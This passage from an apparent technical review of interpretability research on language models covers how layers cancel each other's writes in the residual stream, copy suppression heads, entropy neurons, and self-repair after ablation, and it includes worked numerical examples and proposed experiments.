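If layers reject specific guesses, an MLP should damp the previous write at its own token more than it damps an unrelated vector. But as noted earlier, gated MLPs damp another token's write slightly more, which counts against this idea. In Llama 3.1 8B, the damping was 0.263 along the token's own previous write, 0.289 along the same layer's write at another token, and 0.255 along a random direction.

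Dam and Gopalakrishnan also repeated the Jacobian analysis on the same text as Patrawala and colleagues, with the same method of choosing cases and two extra vectors for comparison:

| Vector | Top eigenvalues below −0.75 | Top eigenvalues above 0.25 | Average response along the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token's own previous write | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Same layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
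| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The two clusters also appear for another token's write, even though that write was never in the stream at this position. They therefore do not show that a layer selects what to reject at a particular token. Layers treat some directions very differently from others, but those differences apply to the kinds of vectors that layers write in general.

One difference in the table could still support part of propose-and-reject. The layer reinforces more of the strongest directions in the token's own write (29%) than in another token's (16%). This might be because the layer selectively keeps correct guesses, or only because both layers respond to the same content in the stream. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows no sign of extra removal specific to the token's own write.

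Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that their tests compare whole directions, not individual features. A layer could remove "hundred" and "thousand" at "202" while treating the write as a whole like any other. Their results therefore take away the main evidence for propose-and-reject but don't show that it is false.

The two explanations have different consequences for steering, in which researchers add a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Effective steering can require up to ten times a feature's usual maximum strength, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that later layers may be correcting the added vector. They propose steering along directions that the next layer does not correct. If Dam and Gopalakrishnan are right, the next MLP would weaken most added vectors, including those that fit the context, but neither group tested this.

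### Training without the negative side of the gate

To find out whether closed gates cause the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 249 million tokens. They multiplied the value of SiLU at every closed gate by a factor that fell gradually from 1 to 0, then trained for another 118 million tokens with the factor at 0. They also trained a control copy on the same text with its gates unchanged. They ran the experiment three times with Qwen2.5-0.5B and once with Llama-3.2-1B.

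| | Cosine before | Control afterwards | Without the negative side | Extra loss compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.184 | −0.170 | +0.021 | 0.165 nats |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.222 | −0.181 | +0.148 | 0.341 nats |

The cancellation disappeared in both models, while most of it remained in the controls. This result is the strongest evidence that closed gates cause the opposition, because the experiment changes the gates instead of only measuring them.

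The models also became worse, but a separate experiment makes it unlikely that general damage explains why the cancellation disappeared. In ten gated models, without retraining, Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the smallest half of the gate values to zero, most of which came from closed gates. The average damping fell to between 74% and 89% of its original level. When they instead removed values from open gates at random until the loss was equally high, the damping changed by no more than 2%.

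The extra loss of 0.165 nats (units of prediction error based on natural logarithms) is considerable. It means that Qwen gave the correct token about 15% less probability on average (geometric mean). But this does not show that cancellation is useful, because closed gates also help the model write new content. Qwen's co-writing fell from 0.208 to 0.082 without the gates' negative side. The model had also relied on these gates throughout its original training. Its disadvantage on held-out text was still shrinking when the experiment ended, so longer training might have reduced the extra loss.

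In small models trained from scratch, however, removing the negative side barely changed the loss. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained versions of a 51-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each. The average loss was 3.439 without the negative side and 3.441 with it, although removing it cut the damping by about two-thirds. A pair of 125-million-parameter models trained on 12 billion tokens also ended with nearly equal losses.

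This suggests that small models can learn equally well without the contraction, but it provides little evidence about cancellation. None of these models showed cancellation, even with ordinary gates, so removing the contraction could not have reduced it. The smaller experiment had two runs per version, so it would also have missed a difference of less than about 0.01 nats.

A better test would train versions of a model with and without the negative side from scratch, at a scale where cancellation normally appears. If the version without it did equally well and its layers did not oppose each other, the cancellation would probably be a by-product of the gates. If that version instead developed cancellation through weakening neurons, as Pythia-160M does, that would suggest training favours cancellation itself. Researchers would still have to show that the benefit came from freeing room in the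 stream.

### Writes that oppose the whole stream

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compares each layer's write with everything already in the stream, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths word problems. The cosine was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a few layers, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half, then turned sharply positive around the middle. Csordás et al. interpret negative values as erasing features and positive values as strengthening them.

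*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found the same pattern in 12 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each model was tested on three sets of questions. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the change from negative to positive came between 56% and 75% of the way through the model. Its position did not vary consistently with the model's size, the difficulty of the questions, or training on long chains of reasoning.

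"Erasing" is a stronger claim than this measurement supports. Suppose the stream is (3, 2) and a layer writes (−0.3, −0.2). The cosine between the two is −1, the minimum, but the layer has only shortened the stream, and normalisation undoes the change. If the layer instead writes (−3, 5), the stream becomes (0, 7), which removes the value on the first axis even though the cosine is slightly positive, at 0.05.

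Csordás and colleagues mention two related limits of the cosine. If features overlap in superposition, it does not neatly separate old features from new ones. And if a layer erases or strengthens some features while writing new ones, the new ones do not show up in it.

The late positive phase fits better with the researchers' other results. Skipping a layer in the model's second half had little effect on what later layers wrote but changed the model's predictions. The researchers conclude that these layers mainly refine the prediction for the current position. A layer could do this by strengthening what the stream already contains.

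### Why weights and writes can point in opposite directions

These measurements seem to contradict the neuron weights. Gerstner and Schütze found that the typical neuron is a strengthening one in early layers and a weakening one in the last layers. Yet the writes mostly oppose the stream in the first half of the layers and reinforce it in the second.

Gates could explain the difference. With z for the normalised stream, one gated neuron's write has the following dot product with it:

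SiLU(w_gate · z) × (w_in · z) × (w_out · z)

If the output weight points in exactly the same direction as the linear input weight, the last two factors have the same sign, so the gate determines whether the neuron adds to the stream or opposes it. If the two weights point in exactly opposite directions, the gate has the reverse effect.

Suppose a layer has four strengthening neurons, and the last two factors multiply to 1 for each. Three gates are closed, each with a SiLU of −0.2, and one is open, with a SiLU of 0.5. The total is −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the layer opposes the stream even though every neuron is a strengthening neuron. If the open gate had a SiLU of 1, the total would be +0.4. The sign of the total therefore depends on how far the gates are open as well as how many are closed.

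By the same reasoning, weakening neurons with closed gates could reinforce the stream in late layers. Researchers have tested only part of this explanation:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A closed gate reverses a neuron's effect | Gerstner and Schütze observed this in individual neurons |
| These reversals add up to a contraction in the middle layers | Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured it for directions perpendicular to the stream |
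| The contraction makes early writes oppose the stream as a whole | Untested, because their damping excludes the stream's own direction |
| Closed weakening neurons make late writes reinforce the stream | Untested |

OLMo-1B provides some further evidence that weight cosines are a poor guide to what layers do. When its successive layers first began to oppose each other during training, the median cosine between its neurons' linear input and output weights was −0.30, and most of the damping came from weakening neurons with open gates. The layers still opposed each other at the end of training, even though the median had risen to 0.04, and most of the damping then came from strengthening neurons with closed gates.

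Researchers could test the remaining steps by splitting each MLP's write by neuron type and gate state, then measuring how much each group contributes along the stream. They would also have to account for attention, which these neuron weights do not describe.

### What a negative cosine can show

Successive writes with a negative cosine oppose each other, but the opposition may involve no information about the text. In ProSparse-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B that uses a ReLU-type gate, the average cosine is −0.218. The opposition comes from attention, which writes against a vector that all tokens share, while the MLPs hardly damp the previous write. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan subtracted each layer's average write, the cosine rose to +0.058.

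A positive cosine does not rule out removal either, so a search for negative cosines would miss some cases. GPT-2's successive writes have an average cosine of +0.148 after the same kind of correction, yet its MLPs write less in the direction of the previous write, by 14% of that write's length.

To look for deletion, researchers should therefore remove a write from a layer's input and compare the layer's response with its response to other vectors. If the layer damps that write much more than the other vectors, a probe can test whether the information in the write becomes harder to recover. Testing propose-and-reject would also require following individual features from one layer to the next. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to split a stream vector into features, could make this possible.

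## Heads and neurons that suppress a predicted token

A layer's write mixes many features, so it is hard to tell which ones the next layer removes. Suppression of a token that the model is on course to predict is easier to study because it acts along a direction with a known meaning, that token's output vector. Some attention heads and MLP neurons write in the opposite direction to these vectors, even when the prediction is correct.

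### Heads that lower the correct name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference is 3.56.

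To find the heads that affect this difference directly, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, the replacement made the difference much smaller. These "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. For two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, the replacement made the difference larger, so in the intact model both heads lower the correct answer's logit. The researchers called these two heads negative name movers.

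The two negative heads also attend to names, but they write the opposite of what a name mover writes. Wang and colleagues passed the early-layer representation of each name through the negative of a head's OV matrix and then through the output matrix. For the negative heads, the name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues speculated that training keeps heads that work against the right answer because they help the model hedge. Without hedging, a confident mistake incurs a high loss. They could not test this well with their sentences, because the model almost never gets them wrong.

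### How L10H7 chooses a token and lowers it

L10H7 is the copy suppression head described earlier, which McDougall and colleagues studied on ordinary web text in 2023. In one of their examples, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the next word is "passwords". Earlier layers predict "Adobe" again, then L10H7 attends back to "Adobe" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "passwords".

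The 5% of predictions where L10H7 mattered most account for half of its total benefit. In a sample of these, 80% showed all three steps: the copied token was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

The head's weights provide separate evidence for the second and third steps. For the third, McDougall and colleagues calculated how L10H7 would change every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On web text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token's logit was among the ten most lowered 78% of the time. When another token's logit fell further, that token was usually a close variant, such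 as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

For the second step, they set the head's query to one token's output vector, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared the head's attention scores for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the predicted token itself got the highest score.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and output vectors, so the head might attend to any token that resembles its query. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used the representation of the current token as the query instead of that of a predicted token. The match was much weaker, so the head responds mainly to predictions.

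On real text, however, the predicted token's output vector accounts for only part of the head's query. When McDougall and colleagues kept only that part, attention to the token often fell sharply. They could not identify what the rest of the query represents.

### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of L10H7's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each position, they kept the head's output from only the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They then kept only the part of the remaining output that lowered the attended token's own logit.

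They compared this reduced head with a version whose entire direct contribution they had replaced with its average. For each version, they measured the KL divergence D between the model's normal and altered predictions, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

share explained = 1 − D(reduced head) / D(removed head)

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect overall, and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions that the head changed most. A share of 77% would mean, for example, that removing the head gave a divergence of 0.100, while reducing it to copy suppression alone gave 0.023.

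This share is 82% when measured by the average change in loss, where helpful and harmful changes can cancel, but 45% when measured by the average size of those changes. The two parts of the procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many heads that aren't negative, though L10H7 had the highest share of any head in the last three layers.

The reduced head also keeps the real head's attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter. A stricter version recalculated these weights using only the output vectors of tokens in the text and explained just 25%. The figure rose to 61% after the researchers included related tokens and fitted a scale and an offset for each token. Copy suppression therefore explains what L10H7 writes better than it explains how strongly the head acts on a particular text.

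### When lowering a copied token helps

A language model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Suppose only three tokens can follow "All's fair in love and", and a head lowers the logit of "love" by 2:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after | Change in loss if this token is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | 5 | 0.87 | 3 | 0.47 | +0.62 |
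| "war" | 3 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.47 | −1.38 |
| "peace" | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.06 | −1.38 |

If "love" is correct in a fraction q of such cases, the average change in loss is 0.62q − 1.38(1 − q), so the head reduces the average loss when q is below about 0.69. At q = 0.5, the head raises the loss in half the cases but still reduces the average by 0.38. If the original 87% was accurate, the same write would raise the average loss by 0.35. Lowering a copied token's probability therefore helps only when the earlier layers overestimate it, and even then, lowering it too far raises the loss.

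L10H7 similarly reduces the average loss, even though it hurts almost as many predictions as it helps. This also explains why it suppresses "Mary" in Wang and colleagues' sentences. The copied name is nearly always right in those sentences, so suppressing it usually hurts, but many copied tokens in ordinary text are wrong, so suppressing them can help.

The example fits both earlier explanations, that the head corrects naive copying and that it calibrates the model in general. Some evidence favours calibration. L10H7 raises the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, while most heads in GPT-2 Small lower it. L10H7 also reduces overconfidence, as noted earlier. McDougall and colleagues add that removing the head turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one, but their measurement implies the opposite, so this is probably a slip.

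One could distinguish these explanations by removing the head and then dividing all the logits by a constant chosen to minimise the loss. This lowers confidence without favouring any token. If it recovered most of the lost performance, the head's main contribution would be general calibration, whereas if it recovered little, it would matter which token the head suppresses.

### Copying comes first in training

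Checking when negative heads appear during training is another way to distinguish between the explanations. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did this for the Mary and John task, using checkpoints from three Pythia models.

All three models go through a stage in training where they prefer the wrong name. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model favours "Mary" over "John" in only 31.7% of sentences, partly because some heads copy the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' output with their average output over sentences without a repeated name, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to about 0.05.

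In the fully trained model, another head, L8H9, lowers the logit of "John". At step 2,000, it places less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" and hardly changes the logit. Its attention there is 85% at step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied only the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. The average logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, which is 35% of the improvement that the rest of training brings. The corresponding heads recovered 68% in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

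This order supports the theory that suppression develops in response to naive copying, but doesn't prove it. Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might cause copying to develop first for some other reason. A third theory, from McDougall and colleagues, is that negative heads form because a shared matrix for embeddings and output vectors makes a model repeat the current token. The results count against this theory because Pythia uses separate matrices.

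The Pythia heads may also work differently from L10H7, which attends to whichever name the earlier layers favour. The fully trained models correctly predict "Mary", but L8H9 attends to "John" and suppresses it. L8H9 may therefore respond to the repetition of "John" rather than to a prediction, unless the residual stream still favours "John" when the head reads it.

### Larger and newer models

McDougall and colleagues applied their attention test to every head in GPT-2 Medium, and two stood out. Both were among the three heads that most suppressed the correct name in the Mary and John task. The researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

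In a 2024 version of the work, McDougall and colleagues extended the search to Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. These models also have copy suppression heads, but each head lowers logits much less. The researchers suggest that suppression is spread across more heads in models that have more of them. On the Mary and John task, the Llama-2 heads did not divide clearly into those that raise the correct name's logit and those that lower it. McDougall and colleagues did not work out the mechanism in any of these larger models, and as of October 2026 no one appears to have repeated the full L10H7 analysis in a newer model.

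The closest evidence from newer models comes from work on negation. When "not" appears in a question, the model has to move away from the answer it would otherwise give. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies five heads in Gemma 3 12B that contribute to this shift. Replacing these heads' outputs on the negated question with their outputs on the question without the negation moved the balance between the original answer and the alternative 21.4% of the way back, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads. In Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 29.5% and 12.0%.

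For one head in the larger model, the researchers restored only what it copied from the answer's own tokens. The original answer's log-probability rose by 0.129 nats, and the alternative's fell by 0.028. This resembles copy suppression, since the head lowers the probability of an answer that appears in the text. However, the experiment changes what the head writes under negation, so it does not show that the head responds to an earlier layer's prediction.

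*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that attention in the middle layers both builds a representation of the negated idea and suppresses words related to the original one, such as "European" when "Europe" is negated. The researchers found such suppressed words in just over 30% of their examples and concluded that building the new representation plays the larger role in how models handle negation.

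### Neurons that lower particular tokens

MLP neurons can also suppress tokens, but each neuron's weights determine which ones. Gurnee and colleagues compared the output weights of GPT-2 neurons with every token's output vector. Some late-layer neurons have weights with an extreme similarity to the vectors of a small set of related tokens. If the similarity is positive, the neuron raises the probability of those tokens, and if it is negative, the neuron lowers it. One neuron lowers the probability of every whole number between 1700 and 2050, most of which usually refer to years.

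Suppression neurons typically come in later layers than prediction neurons. This order is consistent with a model first promoting a broad set of tokens and then suppressing some of them, but it does not show that the suppression neurons respond to the prediction neurons. A suppression neuron can also make the model more confident. If "1850" is a rival to the leading token, suppressing it raises the leading token's probability.

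Most suppression neurons do not delete what they read. In OLMo-7B, almost none belong to a depletion class. For example, a neuron can read one direction for evidence that the next word is not a year and write along another to make years less likely, which leaves the evidence in the stream.

### Neurons that change confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines neurons that lower confidence without targeting any token. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, these "entropy neurons" have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the relative logits. Training penalises large weights, so neurons that keep them probably do something useful.

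Stolfo and colleagues found that the output matrix barely responds to about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely along these. Writing along them lengthens the stream vector, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

Suppose the output vectors of tokens A and B are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that the output matrix ignores the second axis. An entropy neuron then adds (0, 3):

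| | Stream | Normalised first coordinate | Logit difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (3, 1) | 1.34 | 2.68 | 94% |
| After | (3, 4) | 0.85 | 1.70 | 85% |

The neuron lowers the model's confidence but leaves A ahead, and it subtracts nothing from the first axis. This is calibration by dilution.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once normally and once with the normalisation's scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same in both cases. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect. Direct logit attribution would miss these neurons because it also treats the final normalisation as fixed. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2 7B.

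One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small appears to hedge against confident errors. It reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong, but slightly raises it when the model is right. For instance, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduces the loss from that error.

The same neuron becomes more active when the model copies earlier text. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which makes the second half easy to predict. When they prevented the neuron from rising above its average first-half level, the entropy of the model's predictions in the second half fell by up to 70%. The neuron depends partly on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Disabling three of these heads brought the neuron's activation close to its level before the repeat.

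In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 also lowers the copied token's logit when random text repeats. The entropy neuron counteracts copying too, but by lowering confidence in whatever the model predicts.

Token-frequency neurons adjust confidence in another way. When a model has little information about the next token, it tends to rely on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues represented these frequencies as a direction in logit space, with positive values for common tokens and negative values for rare ones. They found neurons in Pythia-410M whose effect on the loss depends largely on this direction.

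One of these neurons makes predictions less confident by moving them closer to the overall token frequencies. Surprisingly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the rest of the model, which predicts common tokens more often than their frequencies justify.

The four kinds of component therefore affect predictions differently:

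| Component | What it writes | Effect on confidence | Effect on the order of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression head | Against a token the text contains and the model predicts | Usually lowers it | Can change the top token |
| Suppression neuron | Against a fixed set of tokens | Lowers or raises it | Can change the top token |
| Entropy neuron | Along directions the output matrix barely reads | Lowers it as the neuron's activation rises | Almost none |
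| Token-frequency neuron | Towards or away from common tokens | Lowers or raises it | Can change the top token |

### Whether suppression manages memory

Entropy neurons are poor candidates for memory management because they add length to the stream without removing anything. Copy suppression is a better candidate because L10H7 opposes a direction that earlier layers wrote to, and its response depends on what they wrote. In the Mary and John task, McDougall and colleagues changed only the input to the negative heads, replacing the name movers' outputs with those from a sentence about other people. The negative heads then attended almost equally to both names instead of favouring "Mary".

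A rejected prediction could also get in the way of later layers. GPT-2 Small has only one more layer after L10H7's, so the head could free little room for further computation there. In other models, suppressing heads occur earlier relative to the end:

| Model | Head | Layers in the model | Layers after the head's layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | L10H7 | 12 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 12 | 3 |
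| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 24 | 11 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 16 | 4 |
| Llama-2 7B | L26H28 | 32 | 5 |
| Llama-2 13B | L30H24 | 40 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | L34H13 | 48 | 13 |

However, L10H7 opposes a direction that represents a prediction the output matrix has not yet used, whereas memory management would remove a value that the model had finished using. As with the neurons that oppose the current token, suppression would help even in a model with unlimited room, so a lower loss does not show that the freed room helps.

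To test whether later components compute better because of what the head removed, an experimenter would hide the head's write from them but leave it in the final stream. This holds the head's direct effect on the output fixed, so any increase in loss would come from what the later components do differently.

McDougall and colleagues came close to this test when they compared the paths through which L10H7 acts. Replacing the head's direct contribution to the output with an average raised the loss by 0.0102 nats, while replacing only what later components read from it raised the loss by 0.0016 nats. About half of this smaller increase involved L11H10, the other negative head. If L11H10 receives no signal that L10H7 has already suppressed a token, it suppresses the token again, and the combined suppression is too strong.

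That leaves about 0.0008 nats for all other effects on later components, less than a tenth of the direct benefit. This remainder need not come from freeing space in the residual stream. For example, a later MLP might respond to the leftover prediction by strengthening it, which would be an error in predicting the next token rather than interference between unrelated features.

A control experiment could separate these possibilities. It would let L10H7 work normally but add the output vector of an unrelated token to what the later components read, at the same strength as the prediction that L10H7 removed. If this did as much harm as leaving the original prediction in place, crowding would be a plausible cause. If it did much less, the harm would come from the particular prediction. Pythia-410M would suit this test better than GPT-2 Small, because 11 layers follow its suppressing head and could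 benefit from any room it frees.

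## Self-repair and how it imitates or hides deletion

L10H7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the scores of names that the name movers copy. Ablating the name movers leaves L10H7 with less to suppress, so the correct name's score falls by less than the name movers' direct contribution. This kind of self-repair makes ablation a poor test for deletion, because the result can look the same whether a later component had been cancelling the ablated write or started to replace it after the ablation.

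### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first known case of self-repair in 2022, in the Mary and John task. When they ablated the name movers, other heads, which they called backup name movers, copied the correct name more strongly, and the two negative heads suppressed it less. They suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

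However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues applied resample ablation to one attention or MLP layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the logit of the intact model's most likely next token. For most layers and prompts, this logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect, which is what DLA measures. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because later layers would also lose an input.

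Two changes in later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The second change was that late MLPs that lowered the top token's logit in the intact model lowered it less after the ablation. They called these erasure MLPs and suggested that they might be managing memory.

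For ablations at middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention accounted for more of the restoration after early ablations, but when the researchers ablated the attention layer at layer 23 of 32, almost the entire response came from the erasure MLPs. Most of the apparent repair at that depth therefore occurred because these MLPs had already been lowering the logit and stopped doing so after the ablation.

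"Suppression" would be a safer term than "erasure" for what these MLPs do, because the researchers measured the MLPs' effect on one token's logit, not whether the MLPs removed the vector that attention had written.

### Why deletion and replacement give the same result

Suppose an attention head adds 1 to the correct token's logit. In one model, a later neuron reads the head's output and cancels 0.7 of that increase. In another, a later head contributes nothing at first but adds 0.7 when the first head is removed.

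| | Deletion, intact | Deletion, ablated | Replacement, intact | Replacement, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Later component | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |

Ablating the first head lowers the logit by 0.3 in both models. The models differ in the intact run, where the later component contributes −0.7 in one and 0 in the other. In general, if a head contributes x and a later neuron removes 0.7x, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, even though no other component has replaced its contribution.

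Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this example of a 70% removal to explain what they call anti-erasure: ablating a component also ends the erasure of its output. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In both models above, this is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. The definition therefore counts the end of a deletion as repair.

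### Single heads and anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads, a less drastic change than ablating a whole layer, in several Pythia and GPT-2 models and in Llama-7B. They used up to a million tokens per model from the Pile, a large dataset with more varied text than factual prompts. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the original effect, so ablating a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For some heads, such as L20H14 in Pythia-410M, the head's direct effect had no clear relationship to the damage from ablating it. The researchers concluded that a single explanation for self-repair was unlikely.

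Part of the repair came from individual MLP neurons. In Pythia-160M, the researchers ablated L10H11, which comes just before the last MLP. For each of the tokens where that MLP repaired the most, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The MLP as a whole usually raised the logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's opposing effect. However, choosing the neuron whose contribution rose the most favours neurons that started low, so the result probably overstates how common opposition is.

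A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in its last layer, yet in more than 40% of cases the neuron that repaired the most offset 10% of the direct effect of head L30H8. The neurons involved depend on the text. For head L10H11, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these neurons may suppress different tokens, which would explain why different neurons are involved when the prediction changes.

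### Negative heads and backup heads

In the Mary and John task, McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair came from copy suppression. They ablated three name movers and compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before and after. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, almost all of it through copy suppression.

Backup heads help with the answer after the ablation but, unlike negative heads, make no large negative contribution in the intact model. An analysis of the heads' weights showed that negative heads attend more to a name that the name movers copy, while backup heads attend less to it.

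The backup heads do not seem to respond mainly to the predicted token either. McDougall and colleagues kept the normalisation fixed and removed the correct name's output vector from the change that the ablation made to the later heads' queries. This made little difference to what most backup heads contributed, so those heads must depend on something else that the name movers write.

Rushing and Nanda propose that backup heads are part of a more general process they call iterative inference, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in the stream's draft prediction. On this view, several heads can do the same job, and the output of the first to do it makes the others less active. In support of this, backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text, and they also do so when given the stream that the name movers normally read.

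One head in GPT-2 Medium, L21H1, even responds to its own output in this way. When the researchers added that output to the head's input, its direct effect fell, and fell further when they added three or five times as much. But not all heads fit the hypothesis. Induction heads, for example, do not seem to be subject to self-repair.

### Repair by normalisation

Self-repair can also occur when no later component changes what it writes. Let r be the final stream, u the correct token's output vector and S the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream. If we fold the learned scale factors into u and leave out constant offsets, the token's logit is

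logit = (r · u) / S

An ablation changes the stream by Δh and the divisor from S to S'. The new logit is

logit' = (r · u + Δh · u) / S' = (S/S') × (logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE = (Δh · u) / S is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

Δlogit = (S/S' − 1) × logit + (S/S') × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02 because the stream has become about 2% shorter. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though every later component is frozen.

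This requires the stream to become shorter, which is likely if the head's write points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated L11H2 and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S' was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the last attention layer could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. Only the normalisation could have caused this, because the attention and MLP in each layer of Pythia run in parallel, so no component comes after a head in the last layer.

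A smaller fall in the correct token's logit does not necessarily preserve the prediction, because rescaling can also raise the logits of rival tokens. If a rival in the example has a logit of 12 and the head had no effect on it, rescaling raises that logit to 12.24. The correct token's lead then falls from 3 to 2.55, a loss of 0.45, compared with 0.5 without rescaling. Normalisation offsets more than half of the fall in the correct token's logit but only a tenth of the fall in its lead.

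Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. They sometimes call this a share of the self-repair, but their calculation divides by the direct effect. It also sets negative shares to 0% and shares above 100% to 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalisation offset the whole effect on three tokens in ten and none of it on the rest. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

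### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argued in October 2026 that self-repair looks noisy partly because ablations change the upstream signal by an uncontrolled amount. To control that amount, they compare two texts with opposite answers. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2.5, and the signal is the difference between the two values. On the scale introduced earlier, the dose λ for the true statement is therefore 1 at an activation of 4, 0 at 2.5, and −1 at 1.

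For a text with activation a and a partner with activation a', setting the neuron to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a' − a)

where m is the midpoint. Zero ablation sets v to 0. On the true statement, the dose is 2 × 2.5 / (1 − 4) = −1.67, so the ablation goes past the value for "false". On the false statement, it is 2 × 2.5 / (4 − 1) = 1.67, so the same ablation exaggerates the neuron's normal signal. An experimenter who calls both results "removing the neuron" would combine two opposite changes.

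Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose for an individual pair can be far from 0 when the two activations are close together. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues found had a magnitude of 5.1. In resample ablation, the dose depends on which text supplies the replacement. It is near 1 if that text has the same answer, so little changes, and near −1 if it has the opposite answer.

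### Counterweights in a true/false task

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) whether short factual statements were true. In each model, the verdict depended heavily on one or two "core" neurons. Setting these neurons to the values they had on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between "true" and "false".

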